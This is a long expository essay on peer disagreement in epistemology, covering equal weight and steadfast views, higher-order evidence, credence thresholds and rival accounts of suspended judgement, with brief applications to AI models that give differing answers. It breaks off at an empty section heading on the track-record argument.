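# Peer disagreement: when to keep a belief, lower confidence in it or suspend judgement, for people and for AI models

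## What peer disagreement is

Peer disagreement is disagreement between people who are equally well placed to judge the question that divides them. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and rational belief, ask what each person may reasonably think after learning that the other disagrees. The standard example comes from David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), in which he imagines five friends finishing dinner at a restaurant. They can all read the total, and they agree to add a 20 per cent tip and split the cost evenly. Christensen and one of the friends each work out the shares in their heads. He becomes highly confident that each share is $43, and she becomes highly confident that it is $45.

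Christensen sets the case up so that neither diner has an obvious excuse for ignoring the other. They have divided many bills this way and nearly always agree, and when they don't, each is right equally often. Tonight neither is especially tired, neither has had significantly more wine or coffee than the other, and neither felt more or less sure of the sum than usual. Christensen thinks it quite clear that the diner who got $43 should now be less confident of $43 and more confident of $45. He also thinks, though he admits this is less obvious, that the diner should give the two figures roughly equal credence, where a credence is a degree of confidence written as a number from 0 to 1. In a later paper, *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen says that even philosophers who reject his general approach typically concede that the diner should end up no more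 confident, or not significantly more confident, of $43 than of $45. They dispute how far this conclusion applies to other kinds of disagreement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) points out that the compromise concerns how confident each diner is in each answer, and that both may be able to see that $44 is wrong. So compromising doesn't mean that they should settle on $44.

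Peer disagreement can be described in terms of outright beliefs or credences, which are degrees of confidence. To believe a claim outright is to take it to be true. A person can believe a claim, disbelieve it, or suspend judgement, which means staying neutral on a question they have considered. Credences capture changes that these three attitudes miss. Someone whose credence drops from 0.99 to 0.9 on hearing a dissenter has responded to the disagreement but may well still believe the claim. Christensen works mainly with credences for this reason. Using credences also slightly broadens the meaning of "disagreement", since two people who both believe that the planet is warming count as disagreeing if one of them is much surer of it.

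### Who counts as a peer

Philosophers use the term "epistemic peer" in several senses, and some apparent disputes about how to treat peers are actually about who counts as one. The stricter definitions compare people factor by factor. Thomas Kelly, quoted by King (2012) in *Disagreement*, defines peers as people who are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments that bear on the question and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Catherine Elgin also requires the same training and background assumptions. Bryan Frances gives a longer list of what puts someone in a good position to answer a question: ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent, distractions, biases, attentiveness and intellectual virtues.

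King objects that hardly anyone meets the strict definitions, at least where the evidence is complicated. He illustrates what meeting them would take with two philosophers who disagree about free will. They read the same books and articles, attend the same conferences, talk slowly enough to be sure they understand each other, and keep matching logs of the hours they have spent on the problem. Few people who disagree do all this. If a person's evidence includes experiences and intuitions, as some philosophers think, even this would not be enough, because a person can report an intuition but cannot transfer it to someone else. King allows that two students on their first day of organic chemistry might have the same evidence, but only because they have so little.

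On a looser definition, two people are peers if they are equally likely to get the question right. People who are equal on every factor meet this definition, but so can people whose differences cancel out, such as when one knows more and the other has spent longer on the problem. Christensen's diners qualify largely on their track record, without a comparison of their intellectual virtues. Even on this definition, exact equality is an idealisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with body weight. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but if nobody can tell who is heavier, any decision that depends on their weight will be the same as if their weights were equal. Likewise, someone who has no good reason to think either party is better placed to answer seems to be in much the same position as someone facing a strict peer.

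Two fools could be peers, since they are equally badly placed to judge, but the literature deals with people who are likely to be right. It also mostly concerns people who have reason to *regard* each other as peers, whether or not they are. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga defends this choice by arguing that evidence about other people can mislead. Someone may have every reason to think a wise adviser foolish, and it is then reasonable to treat the adviser as foolish.

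### Equally likely to be right, before and after a disagreement

"Equally likely to be right" is still ambiguous, and two cases from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy bring this out.

In one, a man is very confident that global warming is happening. He thinks his acquaintance Taylor is as likely as he is to judge the matter correctly, because she knows and respects the expert consensus about as well as he does. That makes her his likelihood peer. But if Taylor turned out to deny global warming, he would put the chance that he is right and she is wrong at over 95 per cent. These judgements are consistent because he fully expects Taylor to agree with him, and if she didn't, he would conclude that she had gone wrong somewhere.

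In the other case, Janice and Danny have taken the same mathematics classes for years and get nearly the same grades. They have often reached different answers to homework problems. As far as they can tell, Janice was right in 40 per cent of those cases, Danny in 40 per cent, and both were wrong in the remaining 20. Danny therefore expects that the next time they differ, if neither has a special advantage, her answer will be as likely to be right as his. Janice is his conditional peer, meaning that he judges her equally likely to be right given that they disagree.

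If Danny trusts the record, he should give his answer and Janice's a credence of about 0.4 each, and give the remaining 0.2 to the possibility that both are wrong. So he should think he is more likely to be wrong than right, even though Janice is no better at mathematics than he is.

Even if both diners had much better records, those records would give him no reason to favour his own answer. Suppose that each gets 99 sums in 100 right and that they make their mistakes independently. The first is right and the second wrong in 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 of all cases, the second is right and the first wrong in another 0.0099, and both are wrong in only 0.0001. Among the sums on which they differ, each is right almost exactly half the time. The 99 per cent figure covers all their sums, and they agreed on most of those.

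Taylor's dissent leaves the first man unmoved, but whether he counts her as a peer depends largely on when he is asked. Under the encyclopedia's definition of a conditional peer, he is asked after he has made up his mind about global warming but before he hears Taylor's view, so his confidence in his answer counts against her in advance. Under Elga's definition, he is asked when he is still about to judge the claim, and he counts Taylor as a peer if he thinks that, should they disagree, they are equally likely to be mistaken. He might well have thought this before he had considered the climate at all. According to Christensen, the two camps in the debate are divided mainly over whether he may later use his own reasoning about the climate as a reason to dismiss her.

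This also supports a worry in Gelfert's *Who is an epistemic peer?* that definitions of peerhood tend to include an unstated view about how to respond to peers. Elga's definition seems to do this. Anyone who counts a friend as a peer in his sense has already accepted that the two of them are equally likely to be right if they disagree. The only question left is whether a person can revise that judgement once the disagreement arises. Kelly's definition implies nothing about those odds, so it leaves more open to argument.

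### First-order and higher-order evidence

The bill total, the tip rate and the number of people at the table are first-order evidence because they bear directly on what each person owes. Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well someone has judged the first-order evidence. Philosophers have not agreed on a more precise definition, and they usually introduce the idea with an example.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) describes a pilot called Aisha who is flying a small unpressurised plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps support one answer or the other to a degree of 0.99. She calculates that she has enough, and she has read the evidence correctly. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel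 clear-headed. She also knows that pilots doing this kind of calculation at this height get it right only half the time. Her altitude doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank, but it would seem reckless for her to carry on over the Pacific as confident as before. Someone on the ground looking at the same gauges would not have this reason for doubt.

A peer's dissent, like the altitude, is a sign that one may have reasoned badly. If two people got different totals from one bill, at least one of them made a mistake, and Christensen has no particular reason to think it was his friend. But Chen and Worsnip argue in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* that this is only half of what a dissenter provides. A sign that one may have reasoned badly is not itself a sign that one's conclusion is false, since people can reason badly to true conclusions too. The friend's answer is also testimony.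 She is usually right about sums, so her getting $45 is some evidence for $45, just as it would have been if Christensen had never attempted the sum himself. A peer's opinion is therefore both first-order and higher-order evidence.

In the restaurant case, Christensen thinks he should both lower his credence in $43 and raise his credence in $45. Evidence that he was short of oxygen would justify the first change, but it would give him no reason to favour $45 or any other figure.

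### A rational response and a rational belief

Someone can respond correctly to new evidence and still end up with an irrational belief. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on disagreement, Jack hears a bump in the night and decides that there is an intruder in the house. He lives in a noisy old building with three cats and two dogs, so he should know better. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and infers that the intruder must be downstairs. That inference is right given what he already believed, but his new belief is as unreasonable as the first, because he never had good grounds for thinking that anyone had broken in.

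The same thing can happen with peers. Christensen discusses a case of Kelly's in which two people, Wrong and Wronger, examine evidence that supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. Wrong arrives at 0.7 and Wronger at 0.9. They give each other's opinion equal weight and meet at 0.8. Kelly presented this as an objection, since averaging two badly formed credences surely does not make the result rational. Christensen agrees that 0.8 is not a rational credence for them to hold, but denies that his approach implies that it is. Each has taken proper account of the other's opinion, but only after misjudging the original evidence. All things considered, they ought to reassess that evidence.

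In a companion case, the evidence again supports 0.2. Right starts with a credence of 0.2 and Wrong with 0.8, and both move to 0.5. Christensen holds that 0.5 is now roughly the rational credence for Right, who judged the original evidence well and then received misleading new evidence. Wrong's credence of 0.5 is not rational, because he ignored the original evidence, which gave him a second reason to lower it.

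This seems a fair reply, though it limits what we can expect from advice about disagreement. A rule for responding to disagreement starts from the opinions the parties already hold. If those opinions are poor, following the rule faithfully may not improve them.

### The main positions

Conciliatory views hold that a person should become substantially less confident in a belief when a peer disagrees. The best known is the equal weight view, which holds that a peer's opinion counts for exactly as much as one's own. Elga contrasts it with an extra weight view, which lets a person favour her own assessment somewhat because it is hers. Steadfast views hold that a person may sometimes rationally keep a belief unchanged when a recognised peer disagrees. The right-reasons view, which draws on Kelly's *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006), allows this only for the person who judged the evidence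 correctly.

Two other positions fall in between. As Croce describes it in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, the justificationist view matches the equal weight view in ordinary cases, but a person may keep her belief unchanged if it was very highly justified before the disagreement, as when a companion denies that someone in plain sight is at the table. On the total evidence view, which Kelly adopted in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), what a person may believe depends on the first-order and higher-order evidence taken together.

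The same question comes up when two AI models with similar records answer the same prompt differently. A model given the other's answer, or a person given both, has to keep an answer, hold it with less confidence or give none. As with the diners, how much the second answer should count depends on how often each model is right when they differ and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

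## Keeping a belief, lowering confidence and suspending judgement

After a peer disagrees, a person can lose confidence in a claim and still believe it. She can also stop believing it without suspending judgement, if suspension requires more than not believing, as some philosophers hold. The boundaries between these responses depend on what outright belief and suspension are, and philosophers disagree about both.

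### Belief as a high credence

The threshold account, or Lockean thesis, is the simplest view of how belief relates to credence. On this account, a person believes a claim when her credence in it reaches a certain level, and disbelieves it when her credence in its denial reaches that level. If the level is 0.8, she believes claims in which her credence is 0.8 or more, disbelieves those in which it is 0.2 or less, and neither believes nor disbelieves those in between.

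Suppose a person believes a claim only when her credence in it is at least 0.8. If a peer's dissent lowers her credence from 0.97 to 0.86, she is less confident but keeps the belief. If it lowers her credence from 0.9 to 0.6, she loses the belief. Whether she keeps it is a poor measure of how much she has conceded. The drop from 0.97 to 0.86 raises her estimate of the chance that she is wrong from 3 to 14 per cent without ending the belief, while a drop from 0.81 to 0.79 ends it even though she has conceded almost nothing. Two philosophers could therefore agree on exactly how far a peer's dissent should move her credence and still disagree about whether she may keep her belief, because they put the threshold in different places.

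The account itself does not fix the threshold. Jackson uses 0.7 in an example in *Dilemmas, Disagreement, and Dualism*. The account also has a well-known problem with combinations of claims. If the threshold is 0.8, a person who gives each of two unrelated claims a credence of 0.85 believes each one. But her credence that both are true is only 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, so she does not believe that both are true. Some defenders of the account accept this result, while critics take it as a sign that belief is something other than a high credence.

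### Suspension as a middling credence

Suspended judgement seems to fit naturally between credences of 0.2 and 0.8. In the simplest version of this idea, suspending judgement means having a credence near 0.5, though some philosophers prefer a range of credences. For example, someone about to see a fair coin tossed has a credence of 0.5 in heads, believes neither heads nor tails, and seems as neutral as anyone could be.

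Treating suspended judgement as a credence near 0.5 works less well for questions with more than two answers. Wagner's *Committing to Indecision* (2024) describes someone wondering which planet is the smallest, who can rule out Jupiter and Saturn but has no view about the other six. If he spreads his credence evenly, each of the six gets about 0.17. He is neutral about which of them is smallest, yet none of his credences is near 0.5. If the threshold for belief is 0.8, a credence below 0.2 counts as disbelief, so he disbelieves of each planet that it is the smallest, while being sure that one of them is.

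Questions that a person has never considered are another difficulty for the view that suspending judgement is having a middling credence. Wagner's character Satsuki knows that Saturn has several moons but has never thought about how many. She would be undecided if somebody asked her, but she isn't undecided now. A philosopher who held this view might work out her credences from the bets she would take, and so count her as already suspending judgement. In *Being Neutral*, McGrath suggests a better reading, that such bets may show only that a person is disposed to form an attitude she currently lacks.

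Suppose two weather forecasters are peers, and one gives rain tomorrow a credence of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.9. They could suspend judgement on which figure is better and still believe that it will rain. If peer disagreement instead required them to suspend judgement about rain itself, and suspending meant moving to 0.5, both should say that rain is no more likely than a dry day. That would be absurd, since both have studied the evidence and think it strongly supports rain.

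Jackson describes a similar case from Christensen in which even a small step towards the peer's confidence looks wrong. A doctor works out the dose of a drug and, allowing for her own possible mistakes, is 0.97 confident of the result. An equally qualified colleague independently calculates the same dose and is 0.96 confident of it. Christensen thinks the doctor should now be more than 0.97 confident. Jackson notes that not everyone will share this intuition, but anyone who does should be wary of treating every difference in confidence between peers as a reason for doubt.

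### Suspension as an open question

Suspending judgement may involve more than having a credence of 0.5, even where that credence is right. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended judgment*, argued that suspension is, or at least involves, an attitude, and so is more than a lack of belief. A rock lacks beliefs without suspending judgement. Considering a question without forming a belief about it isn't enough either. In one of Friedman's cases, which Guilielmo retells in *Suspended Judgement Rebooted*, a man starts thinking about a question but drops it when his plumber calls. He has considered the question and has no belief about it, but he hasn't suspended judgement.

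Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, says that suspending judgement is an attitude towards a question. English speakers say that Alice is suspending judgement about whether it will rain, but never that she is suspending judgement that it will rain. They also talk of suspending judgement about how a hacker got into a bank's computers, where it is hard to say which claims would be at issue. If a person's evidence is too weak, she has a reason to go without a belief, but this doesn't explain why she should take up a further attitude. Friedman's answer is that people suspend judgement in order to inquire. In her view, a person suspends judgement on a question if and only if she is inquiring into it.

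Friedman uses "inquiry" to mean a state of mind. A detective and a refuse collector might pick up the same objects at a crime scene, but only the detective is inquiring, because she is trying to find out who committed the crime. She is still inquiring when she goes home for the night, as long as she wants an answer and would notice relevant information.

Friedman argues for the two halves of this view separately. To show that inquirers suspend judgement, she starts from sentences such as "I know who won the election, but I'm curious about who won". These sound terrible, but what they describe can happen. Someone who knows her keys are in her tennis bag may still spend twenty minutes wondering where they are. Friedman concludes that people can wonder about a question while knowing the answer, but that doing so is in some way inappropriate. To explain why this is inappropriate, she proposes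 that wondering, curiosity and inquiry all involve suspending judgement, which conflicts with the belief that comes with knowledge.

She is more tentative about the other half, that people who suspend judgement are inquiring. Anyone who learns that Thomas Jefferson had no Ferrari should stop wondering what colour it was and stop suspending judgement about it too. If suspending judgement is a way of asking a question, it makes sense that both become inappropriate together. The ordinary use of "suspend" also supports her. Officials suspend a match because of rain when they mean to restart it, and otherwise cancel it.

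Friedman argues that a person can exhaust every line of inquiry and still keep the question open, in reply to the objection that people often suspend judgement because they have given up. For example, nobody is likely to discover exactly how many times Henry VIII ate custard in 1512, but there is nothing wrong with remaining curious about it.

Masny (2020), in *Friedman on suspended judgment*, rejects both halves of the argument. Following Avery Archer, he points out that wondering where the keys are may be the only way to jog one's memory, in which case it is sensible even for someone who knows where they are. Where there is a conflict with knowledge, it may not come from suspending judgement. For example, it is inappropriate to intend to run a marathon in under an hour while knowing that the record is over two hours, and we can explain why without assuming that the intention includes a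 further attitude. Masny adds that this style of argument would imply that anyone who has one question-directed attitude has them all. His counterexample is a mildly depressed police detective who investigates a bicycle theft because he wants to do his job well, but isn't curious about who took the bicycle.

Masny also finds a tension in Friedman's treatment of hopeless questions. If suspending judgement involves aiming to answer the question, it should be inappropriate when the answer is out of reach, just as it would be to intend to jump across the English Channel. For disagreement, this is probably Masny's most serious objection, because philosophers often recommend suspending judgement on religious, moral and philosophical disputes that the parties have little hope of settling. Friedman could say that faint curiosity is enough, but McGrath observes that hoping for an answer is not the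 same as aiming at one.

Masny tentatively proposes an account that keeps the aim. On his account, a person suspends judgement on a claim when she neither believes nor disbelieves it, believes that she does neither, and intends to judge it one way or the other. Like Friedman's account, this correctly implies that Satsuki is not suspending judgement, because she has no such intention, and that the forecasters are not either, because they already believe that it will rain.

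The coin case is harder for both accounts. Imagine a bystander who has a credence of 0.5 in heads and doesn't care how the coin lands. He has no wish to find out and no intention to judge, so he hasn't suspended judgement on either account. Friedman doubts that people have attitudes towards questions that don't interest them. That may be true of most questions, but the bystander has a definite credence about this one.

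Friedman thinks that when philosophers argue about whether someone who discovers that a peer disagrees should suspend judgement, they are really arguing about whether that person should drop the belief. On her account, dropping a belief is different from suspending judgement, because someone who drops a belief may also lose interest in the question.

### Being unsure, putting off judgement and committing to indecision

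McGrath thinks philosophers use one name for several states. He uses "agnosticism" for having too little confidence to believe a claim but too much to disbelieve it. He uses "suspending judgement" for putting off judgement with the aim of making up one's mind later or once some condition holds. To inquire is to aim to find out the answer.

His evidence is that a good reason for one of these is often not a reason for another. Someone comparing two insurance plans at midnight knows that she will think more clearly in the morning. That is a reason to put off judging which plan is better, but not to be 0.5 confident in each. In another case, someone reads the only record of whether a political leader ordered a prisoner's torture, which an official is about to destroy. The record makes it about 50 per cent likely that the leader ordered it. She has a reason to be agnostic but not to put off judgement,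 since she will never be better placed to judge than she is now. And an American with no interest in football who is asked whether Manchester United or Chelsea has the better goalkeeper can be agnostic without planning to return to the question.

A person may also be able to put off judgement without being agnostic. McGrath describes a juror who follows the judge's instructions by putting the question of guilt out of her mind until she has heard all the evidence. She seems to be suspending judgement, but perhaps she has no degree of confidence at all until then. Inquiring is also different from putting off judgement. A baseball umpire who is trying to call a pitch immediately is inquiring, but he isn't putting anything off. Someone who stops pursuing a hopeless question is no longer inquiring, but she may still be ready to judge it if evidence turns up.

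These distinctions help with the earlier problem cases. The indifferent bystander is agnostic about the coin, and would be suspending judgement only if he were waiting to see how it landed. In Christensen's restaurant, the friend's answer gives the diner a reason to be agnostic between $43 and $45. If someone at the table has a calculator, the diner also has a reason to put off judgement until they have used it. Most advice to "suspend judgement" when a peer disagrees seems to mean becoming agnostic in McGrath's sense, and whether to put off judgement depends on whether better evidence is coming.

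Wagner agrees that there are several kinds of neutrality, but she thinks suspending judgement always involves committing to indecision. Uriah, an amateur astronomer, is reading theories about what, if anything, happened before the Big Bang, and none has convinced him. He is undecided but has not committed to indecision, so he has not suspended judgement. Agnes, a physicist, has studied the same question for decades and concluded that science will never answer it. She treats her indecision as the outcome of her inquiry and closes the question. Wagner calls this agnostic suspension, a narrower idea than McGrath's agnosticism, which requires only middling confidence.

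A juror called Jane has heard the first of four witnesses and is inclined to think the defendant guilty. She knows that an early opinion might bias her, so she commits to staying undecided until she has heard the other three. Wagner calls this precautionary suspension.

She also describes a kind of suspension in which the person keeps the belief. A lay judge hears an illegally obtained recording and believes what is on it, but the law forbids him to use it, so he reasons about the defendant's guilt as if he were undecided about the recording. Wagner thinks people do something similar when they double-check. A man who believes a film starts at eight may look up the time again without giving up his belief. A diner whose friend gets a different total could also work through the bill as though he had no answer yet. That would be a good way to recheck the sum, but it wouldn't settle how confident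 he should be in the meantime.

Wagner also shows how a colleague's opinion can unsettle someone who is already neutral. Agnes learns that a new theory about the Big Bang has convinced a friend and respected colleague who used to be sceptical. She doesn't know the details, but the news may undermine her reasons for closing the question. If it does, she will go back to being merely undecided and might start inquiring again.

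Guilielmo doubts that suspending judgement involves any commitment. Consider a pedestrian who can't tell whether an approaching car will stop, or a football fan watching a player step up to take a penalty. Neither seems to make a decision about their own neutrality. On Guilielmo's account, people suspend judgement when they have finished examining a question and can only judge it arbitrarily. This lets him answer the case of the man and the plumber, because the man stopped considering his question without finishing. On this account, anyone who has thought about how a fair coin will land and can't tell is also suspending judgement, whereas Wagner would class many such people as merely undecided.

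Part of this dispute is about which state should be called suspending judgement. But Guilielmo's account does not easily fit Jane, who might well be able to reach a verdict after hearing one witness but refuses to. Inability better describes the state of a diner who compares $43 with $45 and can find no reason to prefer either.

### Separating belief from credence

Jackson argues that, contrary to the views discussed so far, a person can become much less confident in a belief without having to give it up. This is because beliefs and credences (degrees of confidence) are separate attitudes, and neither reduces to the other. A belief lets a person take a stand on how things are, while a credence reflects the strength of the evidence. Someone buying car insurance, for example, needs to consider how likely an accident is, and noting that she has no belief about whether she will have one doesn't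 help much. If the attitudes are separate, a peer's dissent could in principle change both, only one or neither. Jackson recommends changing the credence and keeping the belief.

One of her arguments is that belief is too coarse for conciliation. Suppose one peer believes a claim and the other, having thought about it just as hard, suspends judgement. They have no intermediate position to meet at, and if the believer gives up her belief, she has adopted her peer's view entirely. But if their credences are 0.9 and 0.5, they can meet at 0.7, or at another value if a better rule recommends it. Credences also allow someone to move further towards an expert's view than towards a peer's, and hardly at all towards a novice's.

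A second argument is that many able philosophers reject conciliatory views, so anyone who gave up a belief whenever peers disagreed would apparently have to give up the conciliatory view too. On Jackson's proposal, defenders of conciliatory views can keep believing them with reduced credence.

Jackson herself raises the most pressing objection. If a person keeps meeting intelligent dissenters, her credence may fall to 0.00001, and it would be very odd for her to go on believing. One solution is to add a threshold, so that she should give up the belief when her credence drops below, say, 0.7. Jackson says that the person would then be giving it up for the sake of coherence, not because of the disagreement. But the disagreement lowered her credence. Someone who starts at 0.9 and splits the difference with a peer at 0.5 ends up at 0.7 and barely keeps her belief. If she does the same with a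 second peer at 0.5, she drops to 0.6 and should give it up. With a threshold, then, the proposal works in practice like the ordinary threshold account. Jackson leaves open setting the threshold very low or having none, but then she needs another explanation of why anyone should ever give up a belief.

Jackson also considers the restaurant bill, where it seems wrong to keep believing the answer is $43 after a friend has calculated $45. She suggests that either a single disagreement may not require giving up even this belief, or her proposal applies only to beliefs central to a person's life, such as religious, political and moral ones. The restriction seems more plausible, but it needs a justification, because being central to someone's life does not make a belief more likely to be true.

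### Buchak on faith

Buchak offers such a justification in *A Faithful Response to Disagreement*. She treats believing a claim as a gamble that is worth 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, while remaining agnostic has a value M, somewhere in between, either way. The expected value of believing then equals the person's credence. If M is 0.75, believing is better only when that credence is above 0.75. Buchak points out that when several claims are at issue, the required credence varies with the claims and with what else the person accepts, so it is not a fixed threshold.

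With these payoffs alone, someone who maximises expected value never does better by committing in advance to keep a belief than by waiting to see the evidence. Buchak then adds a benefit, b, which a person gets only if she stays committed to a claim and the claim is true. If unfavourable evidence reduces her credence to p, keeping the belief has an expected value of p × (1 + b), and becoming agnostic has a value of M. She does better to keep the belief if p is greater than M ÷ (1 + b).

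In one of Buchak's examples, a person's credence falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the value of agnosticism (M) is 0.75 and the benefit (b) is 0.6. Keeping the belief is worth 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, which is more than agnosticism. Without the benefit, it would be worth only 0.5. Her commitment provides no new evidence for the claim, but it lowers the credence she needs from 0.75 to about 0.47.

Buchak suggests several sources for this benefit. If a friend is trustworthy, it may be better to have believed in him throughout than to have wavered with each rumour. If consequentialism (the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results) is true, a philosopher who sticks with it can spend years working out its implications without repeatedly returning to first principles. If a project to relieve poverty works, steady effort will achieve more than effort that rises and falls with the latest evidence. Buchak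 calls a belief that someone commits to in this way a "conviction". She uses "faith" for committing to act on a claim and keeping to that commitment.

Her account applies only if the person's credence was high to begin with and is now middling, not low, and if the benefits depend on the person following through. Jackson's proposal has no such limits. If the evidence against the belief keeps mounting, the person should eventually become agnostic. Believing that each share of a bill is $43 brings none of these benefits, so the diner should both lower his credence and drop the belief.

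Buchak admits that people who follow her advice will be uncomfortable, because they will hold a belief that they would not form from their present evidence if they were starting afresh, and they may know this. Epistemic akrasia, named by analogy with weakness of will, is believing a claim while thinking that the evidence does not support it. Buchak replies that these people have at most a mild form of it, because the earlier evidence did support their belief and the new evidence is not strong enough to outweigh their commitment. She adds that thoughtful people do feel this discomfort when they stand by their views, and that a theory of disagreement should explain it.

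Others will object that the order in which a person receives her evidence should not matter. On Buchak's account, two people with opposing beliefs could discuss a question until both had a credence of 0.5, and both could still rationally keep their beliefs. Buchak accepts that the order of evidence can matter for convictions but denies that it can for credences.

A further worry is that, as Buchak notes, b has to be very large to justify keeping a belief held with 0.5 confidence. If committing to the opposite claim would bring the same benefit, someone who starts at 0.5 with no commitment also expects 0.8 from committing to either side and only 0.75 from staying neutral, so by the same reasoning she should pick a side.

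It is also unclear that these benefits require belief. The philosopher could develop consequentialism, and the aid worker could stay with the project, while treating the claim they rely on as a working hypothesis. Other philosophers have proposed that people who give up a disputed belief can still endorse the claim, or suspect or speculate that it is true. Buchak says that belief helps people stay committed when they have doubts, and for some people it surely does. Still, her argument supports persisting with a project more strongly than it supports believing the claim behind it.

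### Suspending judgement and deferring action

A doctor is choosing between two treatments for a patient. She prefers one, and a colleague she regards as a peer prefers the other. After they discuss it, she has a credence of 0.5 that each treatment is the better one, and she suspends judgement. She must still give one of the treatments or wait, and waiting also affects the patient.

Suppose that the better treatment cures 80 per cent of such patients and the worse one cures 60 per cent. Starting either one now gives this patient a 70 per cent chance of a cure. Suppose also that a test can show by tomorrow which treatment is better. If a day's delay lowers the chance of a cure by 5 percentage points, waiting gives a 75 per cent chance, and the doctor should wait. If it lowers the chance by 15 points, waiting gives only 65 per cent, and she should start one of the treatments now. Her credence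 is 0.5 in both situations, so what she should do depends on how much the delay lowers the chance of a cure and on what the test can show.

The doctor can treat the patient now without believing that she has picked the better treatment. Wagner distinguishes indecision about what to do from indecision about what is true, and a person can resolve the first while the second continues. Wagner also allows that someone may commit to staying undecided only until they have to act. If no new evidence has arrived by then, though, the doctor has a reason to stop delaying treatment but no new reason to favour either answer.

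A case from McGrath shows the same difference. A game-show contestant has thirty seconds to press a "true" button, a "false" button or neither. Normally she works out the answer, which is making the judgement, and then presses a button, which is a further act. She could press a button at random if the rules made that worthwhile, but she could not make up her mind at random in the same way.

Guilielmo uses Pascal's wager, in which a person must bet for or against God's existence, to argue that agnosticism is only an absence of belief. The bet has no agnostic option, so the agnostic ends up in the same position as the atheist. But someone who has to choose between two actions may still have more than two possible states of mind. The doctor will give one of the treatments even if she never decides which is better.

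People can also defer action without suspending judgement. A doctor may believe with 86 per cent confidence that a dose is right, but still ask a pharmacist to check it because a 14 per cent chance of harming the patient is too high. Similarly, a witness or an AI system may have good reason to decline to answer a question even when the most likely answer is clear.

Someone who suspends judgement may still need to act urgently. Aisha, the pilot who may be short of oxygen, might settle on a credence of 0.5 that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She should turn round while she can still get back safely, and she can decide this without believing that the fuel would run out.

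## The case for giving a peer equal weight

The equal weight view depends on three claims, and a critic can accept some while rejecting others. The first is that a peer's dissent is a reason to think you have made a mistake. The second is that this reason is as strong as your reason to think the peer has made one. The third is that evidence of a possible mistake should change the disputed belief itself, not only your opinion of how well you reasoned.

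Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, points out that the last claim applies just as much to Aisha, the pilot who may be short of oxygen, so anyone who rejects it is objecting to higher-order evidence in general, not just to evidence from disagreement. He concludes that if evidence about a person's reliability should change her beliefs, which philosophers have not settled, then some conciliatory view of peer disagreement probably follows.

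### Why dissent is a reason for doubt

Justin argues that meeting an actual dissenter matters, even though everyone already knows that a clever person might disagree with them about almost anything. In Justin's example, two copy-editors follow a strict style guide and have equally good records. One finds 76 mistakes in an article, and her colleague Rory finds 70. On past articles, they agreed and were right 80 per cent of the time, agreed and were wrong 10 per cent of the time, and disagreed the other 10 per cent, with each of them right in half of those disputes.

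The first editor should be 85 per cent confident in her own count before she hears Rory's. (Justin says 80, but that leaves out the cases where they disagree and she is right.) If Rory agrees with her, she should rise to 80/90, or about 89 per cent. If he disagrees, she should fall to 50. Her 85 per cent already allowed for the chance that he would disagree. She learns from his disagreement that this article is one of the few on which at least one of them has made a mistake.

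Christensen uses a medical case to argue that such news should change the belief itself. A doctor has just worked out a dose when she learns that someone earlier gave her a drug that causes 99 per cent of people to make mistakes in tasks like this. She ought to have the dose checked before handing over the prescription, even if she is in the unaffected 1 per cent. Christensen thinks this is because she can no longer be rationally confident enough that the dose is right. If the news affected only her opinion of her reasoning and left her as sure of the dose as ever, it would be hard to explain why she needs the check.

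Some philosophers separate the two, holding that her belief about the dose should follow the medical evidence, whatever she learns about the drug. Justin mainly objects that this leads to epistemic akrasia, since she could end up believing that a dose is correct while thinking that she ought not to believe it. A third group thinks she faces a dilemma in which every response is defective in some way. Justin considers the question open.

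### Why a peer counts for as much as oneself

If two instruments have equally good records, the fact that one of them is yours is no reason to trust it more. Christensen makes this argument with watches. His year-old Acme says 4:10, and his friend's year-old Acme says 4:20. Her reading gives him some reason to think that her watch is fast, but just as much reason to think that his own is slow.

However, a person can follow his own reasoning and feel its force, so his relation to it differs from his relation to a watch on his wrist. Richard Foley, whom Christensen quotes, holds that when someone disagrees with me, "by my lights, the person has become unreliable", and I usually have no reason to move towards her opinion.

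Christensen asks which peer is more likely to be wrong before they disagree. Suppose two meteorologists, a man and a woman with equally good records, are about to study the same data. Each should say in advance that if he puts the chance of rain at 55 per cent and she puts it at 45, neither is more likely to have made a mistake. He already knows that if they do disagree this way, he will have an apparently convincing argument for 55 per cent. Having that argument later therefore gives him no new reason to favour himself.

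This shows that he should move towards her, but not how far. To show how far, Christensen describes two doctors choosing between two diagnoses. One gives diagnosis A a credence of 0.65 and B a credence of 0.35, and his colleague has the opposite credences. Suppose he knows from long experience that she is slightly more reliable than he is. He should then be slightly more confident of B than of A and treat the patient for B, even though only his own reasoning feels compelling to him. This takes him more than halfway to her credences. If a slight advantage on her side should move him past the midpoint, exact equality should move him to it or very near it.

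The friend's $45 is testimony, which supports the same conclusion. The diner's own calculation gives him a second report from an equally reliable source, and it's hard to see why he should dismiss his friend's report merely because the other is his own. A critic can reply that the diner has the bill in front of him and no longer needs reports. But he gets from the bill to $43 only by the calculation that is now in doubt.

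All these cases have one right answer, and critics have asked whether the equal weight view assumes that any body of evidence supports only one rational opinion. In 2007 Christensen argued from that assumption, though he thought the case for moving toward a peer's opinion would hold without it. One doctor may care more about the simplicity of a diagnosis and the other more about its fit with the data, and perhaps both are reasonable. Christensen thinks it would still be wrong for one of them to order an excruciating treatment while admitting that the evidence supports his colleague's contrary opinion equally well. In an interview with 3:16, he says he has completely changed his mind and now regards how much weight to give a peer as largely separate from whether evidence supports only one rational opinion. Justin separates the two questions by defining peers by their accuracy. Two editors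 with different starting assumptions might both be rational, but at most one of their counts, 76 or 70, can be right.

### The track-record argument

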